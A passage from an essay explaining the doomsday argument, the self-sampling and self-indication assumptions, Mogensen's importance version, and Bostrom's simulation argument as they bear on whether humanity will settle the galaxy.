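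The astrophysicist Richard Gott made a similar argument using time instead of births. If we are observing humanity at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls outside the first and last 2.5%. In that case, humanity's remaining time is between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. Taking that age as 200,000 years, Gott gave humanity between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. At the upper end, settlers making short hops would have just enough time to cross the galaxy, but their civilisation would not last billions of years.

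### Two rules for reasoning from your own existence

The doomsday argument depends on the **self-sampling assumption**, which is that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in your reference class (the group you count yourself as part of). For example, if you are one of 20 guests at a party and learn that the host secretly admires 4 of them, you should think there is a 20% chance that you are one of the four.

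The **self-indication assumption** adds that your existence is evidence that there are many observers. Olum illustrates both rules with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and don't yet know its number. Self-indication makes tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people who could be you.

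Then you look at the door and find that your number is between 1 and 10. Everyone would see such a number after heads, but only one person in 100 would after tails.

| | Chance of heads before you see the number | Chance of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling only | 50% | 99% |
| Self-sampling and self-indication | 1% | 50% |

Birth order works like the room number. Self-indication multiplies the odds of a long future by the number of extra people in it, and self-sampling divides them by the same number because we were born early, so the two cancel exactly. Someone who accepts both rules keeps the odds that the physics and the known dangers support, but someone who accepts only self-sampling has to consider a galactic future almost impossible.

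Olum defends self-indication by showing what happens without it. In his example, astronomers find a 90% chance that a nearby star has exploded, which would damage the Earth without killing everyone. Humanity resolves to settle space if the star has exploded, which would make the total number of people 1,000 times as large. Under self-sampling alone, the chance that the star has exploded drops from 90% to about 1%, so people could apparently change the past by making plans, which Olum calls ridiculous. The answer also depends on who belongs to the reference class, and would change if it included chimpanzees or digital people.

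Self-indication also has an awkward consequence. In an example from Bostrom, physicists have two remaining theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A cheap experiment could decide between them, but a philosopher tells them not to bother, because self-indication already favours the theory with more observers by a trillion to one. Most people think the philosopher is mistaken. Even so, *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects self-indication must accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions.

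Self-indication also makes a galactic future less likely than the cancellation suggests. In 2010 Katja Grace, a researcher on AI and forecasting, noticed that it favours a Great Filter ahead of us. For example, the universe might be crowded, with 1,000 civilisations reaching our stage and only one going on to fill its galaxy, or sparse, with a single civilisation that reaches our stage and succeeds. The crowded universe has 1,000 times as many people in our position, so self-indication favours it by 1,000 to one. If we start from even odds, our chance of success falls from about 50% to 0.2%. Neither rule therefore gives a supporter of the galactic future much comfort, although how far self-indication lowers our chance depends on whether a crowded universe was plausible to begin with.

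### Importance as a warning

Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, bases the doomsday argument on importance instead of birth order. Suppose that about 10 billion people live through the time of perils, and that nobody before or after them matters as much. These people make up 10% of everyone who ever lives if humanity dies out at around 100 billion births, but 0.01% if it reaches 100 trillion. Being one of them is therefore 1,000 times as likely in the first case, so a person who was 95% confident of a long future should lower that confidence to 1.9%.

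Mogensen thinks this version survives the usual reply because, once you know when and where you live, learning how important you are still gives you further evidence about humanity's future, while learning your birth order does not. The claim about importance is open to doubt. In his simplified example, everyone alive now is important whether or not humanity survives, so anyone who already knew the date and the example's assumptions would learn nothing new from being told they are important.

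He suggests that people who accept the argument could become much less confident that we can affect the long-run future. They then need not think the threat to survival is any greater than it looked before. Karnofsky's picture makes our position so surprising because it combines a vast future with exceptional power for people alive today. MacAskill and Mogensen both suggest that the claim about power is easier to give up than the claim about a vast future.

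### Whether we are in a simulation

A galaxy-wide civilisation could also mean that we are living in a simulation. In 2003 Bostrom argued that a society with enough computing power could simulate its ancestors in such detail that they would be conscious and unaware that they were simulated. If many societies did this, most people with experiences like ours would be simulated.

Computing power would not be the obstacle. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If they lived 50 years on average and each mind needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, all human thought to date would take about 1.6 × 10³⁵ operations. The swarm of today's chips described earlier, which performs 1.3 × 10³⁸ operations per second, could perform these in about a thousandth of a second. Simulating the surroundings would add to this, though a simulation would only need the details somebody noticed.

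Let *f* be the share of civilisations at our stage that go on to reach this ability, and *n* the average number of histories like ours that each of them simulates. If simulated histories contain as many people as real ones, the share of people like us who are simulated is

*fn* / (*fn* + 1)

If one civilisation in 1,000 becomes able to simulate its ancestors' history, and each of those runs a million such simulations, about 99.9% of people with experiences like ours are simulated. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilisation at our stage reaches this ability, almost none that reach it run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

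Someone who expects humanity to fill the galaxy with digital people has already given up the easiest objection to the simulation argument, which is that civilisations like ours never get that far. They can still argue that advanced societies would ban such simulations as cruel or find them pointless. But this would have to be true of nearly every society, because one that ran a billion simulated histories would outweigh a great many that ran none. A reader who doubts that computers can have experiences can reject both the simulation argument and the idea of digital people from the start.

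The argument also relies on estimates of computing power based on the physics we observe, which might not apply outside the simulation if we are in one. This objection offers little reassurance, since it applies only if we are in a simulation.

MacAskill's 2019 post connects the simulation argument with the hinge of history. Historians today study the Industrial Revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia, and future societies would probably simulate their most decisive periods more than their quiet ones. People who seem to live at the hinge therefore have especially strong reason to suspect that they are simulated. If they are, the empty galaxy may be only a simulated backdrop, and whoever runs the program could stop it long before anyone reached another star. Preventing extinction inside the simulation would also achieve less, because the operators could use the same computers to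 run something else. MacAskill does not put much weight on this argument himself. He thinks it more likely that some of the arguments for our importance are not very strong.
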